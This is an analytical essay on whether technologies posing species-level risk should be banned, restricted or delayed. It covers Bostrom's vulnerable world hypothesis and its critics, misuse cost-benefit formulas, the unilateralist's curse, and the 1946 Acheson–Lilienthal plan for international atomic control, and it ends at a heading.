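# Should some technologies be kept from spreading? The case for and against restricting specific technologies

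## The claim and the kinds of restriction

Most laws on dangerous technology deal with harms a country can survive. A smaller and more contested set of arguments concerns technologies that might kill most of humanity, or permanently destroy civilisation, if enough people had them. Some writers conclude that the world should ban such technologies or leave them with a few trusted holders. They have argued this about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanomachines and, more recently, advanced AI. Their opponents answer that such control cannot work, comes too late, or gives somebody a power as dangerous as the technology itself.

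The harm at issue is a species-level risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which recovery is doubtful. The proposed remedy is a technology-specific restriction, a rule that limits who may develop, hold or use one named technology and leaves other research alone. Such rules are hard to write because nearly all the technologies in question are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an example from 2021, when two researchers took MegaSyn, a program that searches for new medicines, and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it generated over 40,000 toxic molecules, some of them predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX.

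### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for restricting a technology runs like this:

1. The technology can cause species-level harm.
2. If it spreads, some holders will misuse it or have an accident with it.
3. Defences will not keep that misuse or accident from becoming a catastrophe.
4. A restriction would keep the technology away from enough of those holders, for long enough.
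5. The restriction costs less than the harm it averts.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of these, and the standard objections differ in which one.

People who call control impossible deny premise 4. The philosopher Nick Bostrom largely agrees with them about the difficulty, though he does not favor free proliferation. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wrote that a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built whatever the law says, and that a ban can hardly stop everyone unless the technology needs rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be terminal with nanobots that copy themselves in the wild. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks this is too dismissive of bans, since he finds the locks on his house worth having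 even though they would not stop a determined burglar. The two views are closer than they look, because the value of an imperfect ban depends on the technology. Keeping out nine in ten potential holders is a large gain if each extra holder adds a small chance of disaster, but it mostly buys time if the first extra holder is almost sure to bring disaster.

The "too late" objection also denies premise 4, but only from a certain date onward. Bostrom held that once many parties share a secret or a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard. This applies even more strongly to AI models because, as Anderljung and Hazell point out in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, nobody can take back a model that its developer has put online for anyone to download.

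The complaint about liberty and lost benefits is an objection to premise 5. Enforcing a restriction requires monitoring, which can also be used for other purposes. Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting because it makes rules enforceable, but he conceded in a footnote that dictatorships could use it too. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default.

The worry about concentrated power bears on premise 2 as well as on the drawbacks counted under premise 5. The few who keep the technology are also holders, so premise 2 applies to them, and a monopoly may well make them more willing to use it.

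The remaining premise, premise 3, depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether a technology, once widely held, helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this balance depends on the objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved, and that it can shift as both sides spend more. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through software flaws, extra investment on both sides first favours the attacker, who finds gaps the defender has not covered, and later favours the defender, who runs out of gaps to cover. They doubt that missile defence follows this pattern. Attack might therefore be easier than defence for a technology this year but not after ten years of spending, or it might stay easier forever, so premise 3 needs separate evidence in each case. Advocates of d/acc, a programme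 of building defences without central control, focus most of their argument on this premise.

### Five things that "restriction" can mean

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word for several policies.

Under a ban for everyone, nobody may have the technology, including governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an example. Anderljung and Hazell would put some AI systems in the same class, such as DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs, because they think the world is better without them.

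Limiting a technology to a few holders is morally different from banning it for everyone, because the technology continues to exist and only some are allowed to have it. Nuclear nonproliferation works this way.

Licensed access lets anyone who qualifies use the technology on set conditions, and the licensor can withdraw permission. For drug-discovery models such as MegaSyn, Anderljung and Hazell suggest that owners keep the models on their own servers, filter out compounds above a toxicity threshold, log who asked for what, and run an approval process for researchers who need the toxic results to develop countermeasures.

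People who seek a delay accept that the technology will come, but try to postpone it. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, until they could resolve the safety questions together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines in February 1975, after which research resumed.

Control of inputs or knowledge is a tool for enforcing a ban, a monopoly, a licence or a delay. States restrict the precursors of chemical weapons, the United States began wide-ranging controls on AI chips going to China in October 2022, and some scientific journals screen papers for information that is easy to misuse. Such control works best at a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that everyone who wants the technology needs. Nielsen's example is the Dutch company ASML, which has a de facto monopoly on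 advanced photolithography, the printing of very fine circuits onto chips. The United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China in 2018, and similar limits were still in force in 2024. This kind of chokepoint lasts only until a rival copies the machines, which Nielsen does not doubt is possible but guesses might take well over a decade.

Evidence against one of these policies often has little bearing on another. For example, bans are never perfectly enforced, which is a serious objection to banning nanobots forever but a rather weak one to a two-year delay.

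Another distinction, which applies to all five, is whether the danger depends on who holds the technology. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to bring about harm, which leaves out accidents and incompetence. Misuse in this sense depends almost entirely on the holder, so a licence that screens out would-be murderers addresses the problem. Other technologies are dangerous whoever holds them. Thomas Austin, the grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, wanted a touch of home and some hunting, and he would have passed a background check. If the technology itself is dangerous, limiting it to responsible people reduces the number of chances for disaster but doesn't remove the cause. Only a ban, or a delay until someone finds a safe way to proceed, does that.

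### The arithmetic of many holders

Premise 2 has a simple mathematical core. Let *N* people hold a technology, and let each cause a catastrophe in a given year with probability *p*. The chance that one particular holder does not is 1 − *p*. If the holders act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Put *p* at one in a million. With 10,000 holders the yearly chance is about 1%. With a million holders it is 63%. (It falls short of 100% because, although one catastrophe a year is then the average, some years would bring two or three and others none.)

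Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same reasoning to ask how long a civilisation lasts. If *E* people can end it and each has a yearly probability *P* of doing so, its median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. If *P* is one in a million, that gives 70 years with 10,000 such people and a little over eight months with a million. Sotos put *E* at only about two for nuclear weapons. For biotechnology he considered the roughly 180,000 people who publish frequently on genetic techniques. If all of them could end civilisation, its median survival time would be just under four years at a *P* of one in a million and nearly four thousand years at one in a billion. Nobody has measured *P*, so the formula is poor for forecasting a date, but it does show how fast risk grows with the number of people who have the technology.

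Both of its assumptions are questionable. Holders are not independent if they copy one another, share an ideology or run the same faulty software. For a given average *p*, this makes at least one catastrophe in a year less likely than the formula gives, because catastrophes tend to fall in the same years. If all the holders act as one, the chance falls to *p*.

The assumption that *p* is constant is the less realistic one, since people differ enormously. When individual probabilities are small, the overall risk depends roughly on their sum. If a hundred people out of a million account for most of the danger, vetting that excludes those hundred removes most of the danger, while halving the number of holders at random removes only half. Uncertainty about *p* also matters. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million for everybody. The average is still one in a million, but the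 chance of catastrophe with a million holders is 43%.

The policies also affect different terms in the formula. Limiting the number of holders lowers *N*, licensing mostly lowers *p*, and delay postpones the growth of *N*. In Sotos's version, defence lowers *E* because it leaves fewer people able to end civilization.

### Mistakes without malice

Even if everyone among the million meant well, one of them could still cause harm, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse arises when several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each takes it only if she thinks it would do good. Her estimate of the step's value is the true value *V* plus a random error. When *V* is negative, the step goes ahead if even one agent overestimates it enough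 to think it positive, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average.

If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly approves with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is the same formula as for many holders, but *p* is far larger because honest misjudgement is much more common than a wish for mass death. With *V* at −1 and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a lone agent wrongly approves about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

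One of their real cases is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each kept it secret. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in such a situation should make themselves less likely to act alone by pooling information, holding a vote or raising their own bar for acting. In one version of their model, four agents who cannot communicate do best if each acts only when her estimate of the action's value exceeds 1, whereas a lone agent would act on any estimate above 0. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, stresses that agents can largely escape the curse by allowing for it.

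Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with the clearance to read them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this concession the centre of its case against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse happened to offset excessive deference in past societies. Neither answer is more than plausible. But the historical record is a poor guide to species-level risks in any case, because if a maverick had caused human extinction, no one would have been left to record it.

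The curse works in reverse when any one party can block a step. The party with the most pessimistic estimate then decides, as with the veto in the UN Security Council. The curse also applies to enforcement. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a state refused to regulate a sufficiently lethal nanotechnology, a powerful nation or coalition might have to use force against that state pre-emptively. If several states can strike, the most alarmed one will, whether or not its alarm is justified.

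### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that bans could hold, so he proposed *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Vaccines, for example, should come before the pathogens they guard against. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) sort the technologies to advance into defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes, which are modelled on low-emission energy. The approach depends on foreseeing a technology's effects and changing when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. In an earlier abstract of the paper, they said the approach can still help late in a harmful technology's spread, which partly answers the "too late" objection.

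Nielsen objects to the idea because informed people cannot agree on which technologies are defensive. Many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a missile shield sounds defensive. People also disagree about whether geoengineering is a climate remedy or a menace. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, among the technologies to develop early, because it would help against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way.

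### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell offer the most usable test. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires a capability, the misuse does harm, and society responds. Intervening at the later stages is usually better, because by then it is clear what a person has done. Restricting the capability itself also hinders good uses. They argue that it makes most sense when the harm is large, when later measures would not suffice, and when the restriction can single out misuse.

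They also give a formula for the trade-off, the product of two ratios:

(misuses ÷ uses × average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use) × (true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate × effect on misuses ÷ effect on uses)

The first bracket is the value ratio and the second is the targetedness ratio. The paper's verbal definition of targetedness inverts the fraction, but the formula fits its conclusions. When the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the value it destroys. The paper cites a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, a targetedness ratio of 2.9. If one use in a thousand were a misuse, a filter with that accuracy and the same effect on everything it flagged would break even once the average misuse did about 350 times as much harm as the average legitimate use did good.

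This method works less well when a misuse could cause human extinction. The value ratio then becomes so large that almost any restriction passes, even a clumsy one, and the whole dispute shifts to how probable extinction is. The condition about later stages, however, becomes easy to check, because punishment and compensation require survivors.

Five questions follow for any technology that someone proposes to restrict:

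- What are the stakes? A technology that could kill a city and one that could kill everyone may call for different rules, and so may a demonstrated danger and a conjectured one.
- Is there a chokepoint, and how long will it last? Bostrom's rare materials and large plants are the favourable case, and MegaSyn, built from public data and software, is close to the worst.
- Could anyone detect a violation in time to act on it?
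- Which benefits would the restriction cost, and who would lose them? Anderljung and Hazell worry, for instance, that keeping academics away from frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, would weaken society's ability to find out what is wrong with them.
- Who controls what remains, and who can take that control away from them?

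## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's doubts about bans in 2002 left open what could contain a technology capable of wrecking civilisation if ordinary bans could not. He took up this question in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy, and it cannot put a ball back once drawn.

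The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. That is, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts for over a decade. A 15% death toll is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, but the hypothesis still covers events far short of extinction. Bostrom chose this threshold because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept a lot more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. Setting the threshold below extinction makes the hypothesis easier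 to believe, but it also makes the most drastic remedies harder to justify.

Three features define the semi-anarchic default condition. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that over 99% of people strongly oppose. Even the best-run countries still have murders. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many want money, power and comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

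### Easy nukes

Bostrom's central thought experiment starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that Szilard realises he could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

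Szilard tries secrecy first. If he asks colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the idea. Suppose he and Albert Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed physicists try to guess the secret. Some guess right and tell their friends to impress them. Somebody publishes it to protest the ban. Even if nothing leaks in America, scientists abroad make the discovery independently.

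Once the knowledge has spread, the government tries to control the materials. Civilisation cannot do without metal. The authorities can ban glass and seize batteries, but shards are everywhere and some people have hidden batteries. Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and police raids, and the authorities execute anyone they catch with forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more. The survivors remember how the bomb is made, so the danger returns as soon as someone relearns how to make sheet glass.

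Controlling knowledge, banning research and controlling inputs are ordinary measures, but they fail in this story because the technology has no chokepoint. Real nuclear weapons have one, and Bostrom considers that lucky, since Szilard could not have known on his walk how hard a bomb would be to build.

Such a technology is a black ball only if it is destructive enough as well as easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one group would be enough to end it. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

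### Three more kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom classifies "easy nukes" as a Type-1 vulnerability, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. His other types of vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even without fanatics.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have a strong incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers could hide missiles on submarines and retaliate after an attack, which removed most of the reason to attack first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through fairly well, and each side would have had to fear that the other was about to strike.

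A Type-2b vulnerability arises when a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the combined damage is devastating. Bostrom's example is a planet whose climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that ordinary driving and heating warm it by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a case of bad luck in which everyone agrees to use a technology after reasonable checks, but the checks turn out to be wrong. For instance, a physics experiment might start a process that converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but their calculations could contain mistakes. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb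 would contribute nothing.

Of the four types, only Type-1 is a good fit for a policy of leaving the technology with a few trusted holders.

### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

The hypothesis is conditional, so a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. Bostrom lists four ways such a world might avoid catastrophe: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance.

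Bostrom rejects halting all invention as a general solution. He considers it unrealistic, and he thinks success would be an existential catastrophe because humanity would stagnate permanently. He does support giving up particular lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium with less energy and smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. But if a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon, giving up such work only delays the danger.

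Bostrom also doubts that changing people's motives would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%. The estimate is low because he is uncertain how many destroyers it would take. If a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it may be about as likely to allow a million deaths as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed could therefore fall anywhere across several powers of ten. Halving the supply of attackers helps only if the number needed lies between half the old supply and all of it. That interval covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 7.5% of a range of four powers of ten.

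For Type-2b vulnerabilities, the difficulty is ordinary selfishness. Bostrom imagines an act that saves each person some fraction of a year's income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of under 1% would tempt half of humanity. Raising that threshold from 1% to 2% would help only in cases where the saving fell between the two figures.

That leaves policing and global governance, and some cases need both. If one malicious use of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country without adequate controls would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares a country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

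### The high-tech panopticon

To show what extremely effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom says in a note that the tag's Orwellian name is intentional.

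Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, a hypothetical price. For 7.7 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1% of output in 2019 only if output is measured by purchasing power rather than at market exchange rates. He adds that at this price the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

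Making the system reliable enough would probably be harder than paying for it. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any punishment. In a population of 7.7 billion, one in a million is 7,700 people. If each of them tried once to release a pathogen that could end civilisation, and the system stopped 99.99% of attempts, there would still be a 54% chance that at least one would succeed. Bostrom also says that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. At that ratio, locking up 7,700 plotters would mean locking up 770,000 innocent people.

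Bostrom does not recommend building this, although readers often think he does. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true gives what he calls a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also names some of the dangers: despots could use the system against rebellion, people who know they are being recorded might become bland and timid, and a world government that fell to a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He gives no overall verdict, and says he devotes almost no space to the downsides because they are well known.

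Bostrom's argument for building the surveillance system before a black ball comes into view is harder to set aside. The system would take years to build, while the warning might last only hours or days if a blogger works out how to misuse a newly published laboratory result. It could perhaps be kept on standby until needed. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He hopes technical safeguards could reduce that risk, for example by requiring several independent parties to consent before anyone can use the system, but leaves open how likely this is to work.

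### The missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in November 2018. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that many people in the technology world believe small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs, planes and computers, but that he has never seen a data series showing this for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked for but did not find a strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar on a standard index of weapon lethality, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams.

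A reader of Hanson's post objected that someone who steals a weapon does not pay for the team that supports it. A better reply is that the hypothesis does not predict a trend. In the easy-nukes story, a graph of what one person can destroy stays flat until the day of the discovery. Three of the four types of vulnerability also do not involve lone attackers. But if a flat graph is no evidence against a black ball, it is hard to see what would be, short of discovering every possible technology. Hanson can reasonably ask for more than a possibility before anyone sets up mass surveillance.

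The fact that humanity has not yet drawn a black ball is not very reassuring either. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic of Bostrom, estimates in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022) that humanity has drawn between 220 million and a billion balls. If the number is a billion, the chance that any one ball is black must be below about 0.7 in a billion for there to have been at least an even chance of drawing no black balls. Tabarrok also projects that people could be inventing three billion things a year by 2200. At a risk of 0.7 in a billion per ball, the chance of getting through one such year without a black ball would be one half cubed, or about 12%. Tabarrok doubts, however, that the risk per invention is constant.

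Hanson also worries about any reasoning from extreme scenarios. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he expects policy based on unlikely disasters to be bad too, because there is no good way to weigh extreme scenarios that call for more government against those that call for less. He thinks existing institutions handle such scenarios especially badly, and suggests studying the policy response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology. Bostrom's partial answer is that his threshold is well below extinction, so the scenarios can be somewhat less extreme. But someone who believes the hypothesis could still accept Hanson's conclusion that people should work on improving governance before expanding it.

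### Who would want to destroy the world

Any estimate of the size of the apocalyptic residual is close to a guess. Bostrom's claim that halving the residual would achieve little assumes that many people in it have access to the technology. If the expected number with access is well below one, the many-holders calculation shows that halving the residual would roughly halve the risk. Screening and mental-health care would then look like serious alternatives to watching everyone.

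Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who has edited a book on catastrophic risks with Bostrom, complains in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays little attention to who belongs to the residual. He stresses that its membership is not fixed and suggests that totalitarianism creates a significant part of it. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a badly run surveillance state could produce the people it is meant to catch.

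A novel is weak evidence for this, even alongside the scholars Ćirković cites on the morbid streak in totalitarian movements. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, grew up in democratic Japan. Bostrom's best reply is that one person is enough to cause a catastrophe with the worst technologies, so shrinking the residual helps little unless it shrinks to zero. Against less dangerous technologies, Ćirković's proposal would take few resources and is worth adopting whether or not there is a black ball.

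His other proposal is to identify black balls before drawing them. Engineers build technologies step by step from earlier ones, so he thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which and avoid the dangerous branches. Bostrom already allows that some balls give clues to their colour. But Bostrom also warns that assessing risks can increase them by producing dangerous information. An accurate map of all black balls would be among the most dangerous information anyone could produce.

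### The record of states

Tabarrok's main objection is that Bostrom would entrust the prevention of catastrophe to a state, the kind of actor most likely to cause one. He argues that states have come closer than any other human actors to the 15% threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and by his figures the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world state charged with preventing disaster for ever would have to protect its own power first, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress any invention that might create rivals. It would also need powerful weapons and an AI system that watches everyone on Earth, and Tabarrok considers nuclear weapons and AI the two most dangerous technologies of the time.

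He also doubts that having power leads governments to use it well. Nearly all governments could abolish wasteful farm subsidies but keep paying them, because the farmers who benefit are organised, unlike the taxpayers who lose out. Narrow restrictions can go wrong in a similar way. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey, but North Korea and Iran might continue.

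Instead of control, Tabarrok wants faster invention across more fields, so that antidotes arrive sooner. Good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could all defeat a lethal pathogen without requiring people to wear cameras. Readers of the essay raised two good objections. First, a black ball by definition devastates civilisation by default, so assuming that masks will stop it amounts to assuming it is grey. Second, discovering an antidote is not the same as distributing it, since an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while defenders need protection everywhere at all times. Tabarrok replied that an antidote counts only if it is cheap enough, so a virus costing $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 a dose. This makes his argument consistent, but he still has to show that antidotes that cheap will exist.

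Bostrom has a partial defence against the objection based on the record of states. He claims only that a capable world authority *could* forbid a devastating weapon, not that it would, and he concedes in his notes that surveillance might give leaders more scope for foolish decisions. He treats regimes that slaughter their own populations as a special case of his Type-2a vulnerability. One of Tabarrok's readers suggested that intense surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period and only for certain activities, but Bostrom quotes a warning that such a system would be difficult to dismantle. Tabarrok's case is strong against the full panopticon but much weaker against inspecting a few kinds of laboratory, and he allows that modest international policing of risky technologies could do some good.

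### When there is nowhere left to compare

The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument eleven years before Bostrom's paper, in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), which appeared in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

His argument is about succession. In extracts from the chapter, published on Econlib as *What the Future Holds*, he observes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Foreign armies ended Hitler's. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. To last, a regime needs successors who still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders see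 abroad undermines their faith. A world government would face no foreign armies and have no freer countries for its future leaders to learn from. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that nobody could escape its policies by moving away.

The usual reply is that this requires several unlikely steps. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This reply is weakest in the case Caplan describes, where a world government already exists and someone only has to capture it. A better objection is that free neighbours undermine totalitarian regimes less reliably than he suggests. North Korea, which borders a rich democracy, has twice passed power from father to son.

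Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one that frightened governments would rush through in a crisis. He also says that the world needs to coordinate only on the gravest dangers, so his argument gives no reason to want a government with wider powers than that requires. Caplan's objection has little force against a treaty body that inspects enrichment plants. But Bostrom also says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would be sufficient, which is close to the situation Caplan fears.

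### Whether everything gets invented in the end

Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment rests on his older technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which draws partly on the paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, discusses what this means for bans. Sandberg accepts that the conjecture cannot be literally true of every machine, since there are even fairly simple machines that no one will ever build. The conjecture concerns what an advanced civilisation could do if someone in it wanted to.

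The conjecture does not specify when a technology will be invented. Charles Babbage was designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s. Workshops of the time could probably have made the parts, but engineers completed most of one of his machines only in 1991. If neglect can delay an invention for well over a century, a ban might cause a similar delay.

Sandberg surveyed actual bans and found mixed results, with none fully effective. In 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol against blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and governments have shown little interest in them since. Most countries successfully banned human cloning, but hardly anyone wanted it. Laws against recreational drugs have drastically reduced scientific research on them, while smugglers and illicit chemists have kept innovating. Sandberg agrees with Bostrom that a technology is easier to ban if it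 requires large industrial plants. He finds that bans also tend to work when few people want the technology or when a single authority sets and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private, have strong reasons to want it, or answer to many different regulators.

If a ban on a black ball has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about even odds of lasting 69 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. Sixty-nine years is plenty of time if the ban only has to last until a vaccine is developed, and Bostrom thinks even a month's delay can matter when each month of exposure carries a real risk. If no defence is ever possible, the ban only delays the catastrophe, unless something keeps the yearly chance of failure near zero indefinitely, as the freedom tags were meant to do.

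## Nuclear weapons

Governments have tried for eighty years to limit who holds nuclear weapons, which makes this the longest test of whether such a limit can last. The first American proposal, for international control of atomic energy, was more ambitious. In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study the idea. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company; the physicist Robert Oppenheimer; and three industrial executives. Seven weeks later they delivered what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

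### A plan to own the dangerous steps

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) expected the American monopoly to erode within five to twenty years. They unanimously rejected the obvious remedy, a treaty outlawing the bomb and enforced by inspectors.

Their reason was that civilian and military atomic energy use the same mines and mostly the same plants. An inspector at a lawful plant therefore has to work out what its owners intend, or notice a small amount of material going missing. By one estimate, a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Able scientists would not want the job, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a factory that used a new process. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason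 to cheat too.

The consultants proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every enrichment plant and plutonium-producing reactor, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors whose fuel the Authority had "denatured", meaning treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, because a country that opened its own uranium mine would be in violation whatever its purpose. The rest of the world would then have years of warning before that country had a bomb.

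This could work only because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants said the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron, which is roughly the situation in Bostrom's easy-nukes story.

The consultants also considered what would happen if a country seized the Authority's plants on its territory. Because the Authority could not stop a seizure by force, they wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that the other powers would have similar plants to fall back on. The plan offered warning and a balance of power, but could not guarantee that nobody would build a bomb. Denaturing was also weaker than it sounded, because the consultants admitted that a country could reverse it with a large effort. They guessed that it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few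 weapons.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet refusal

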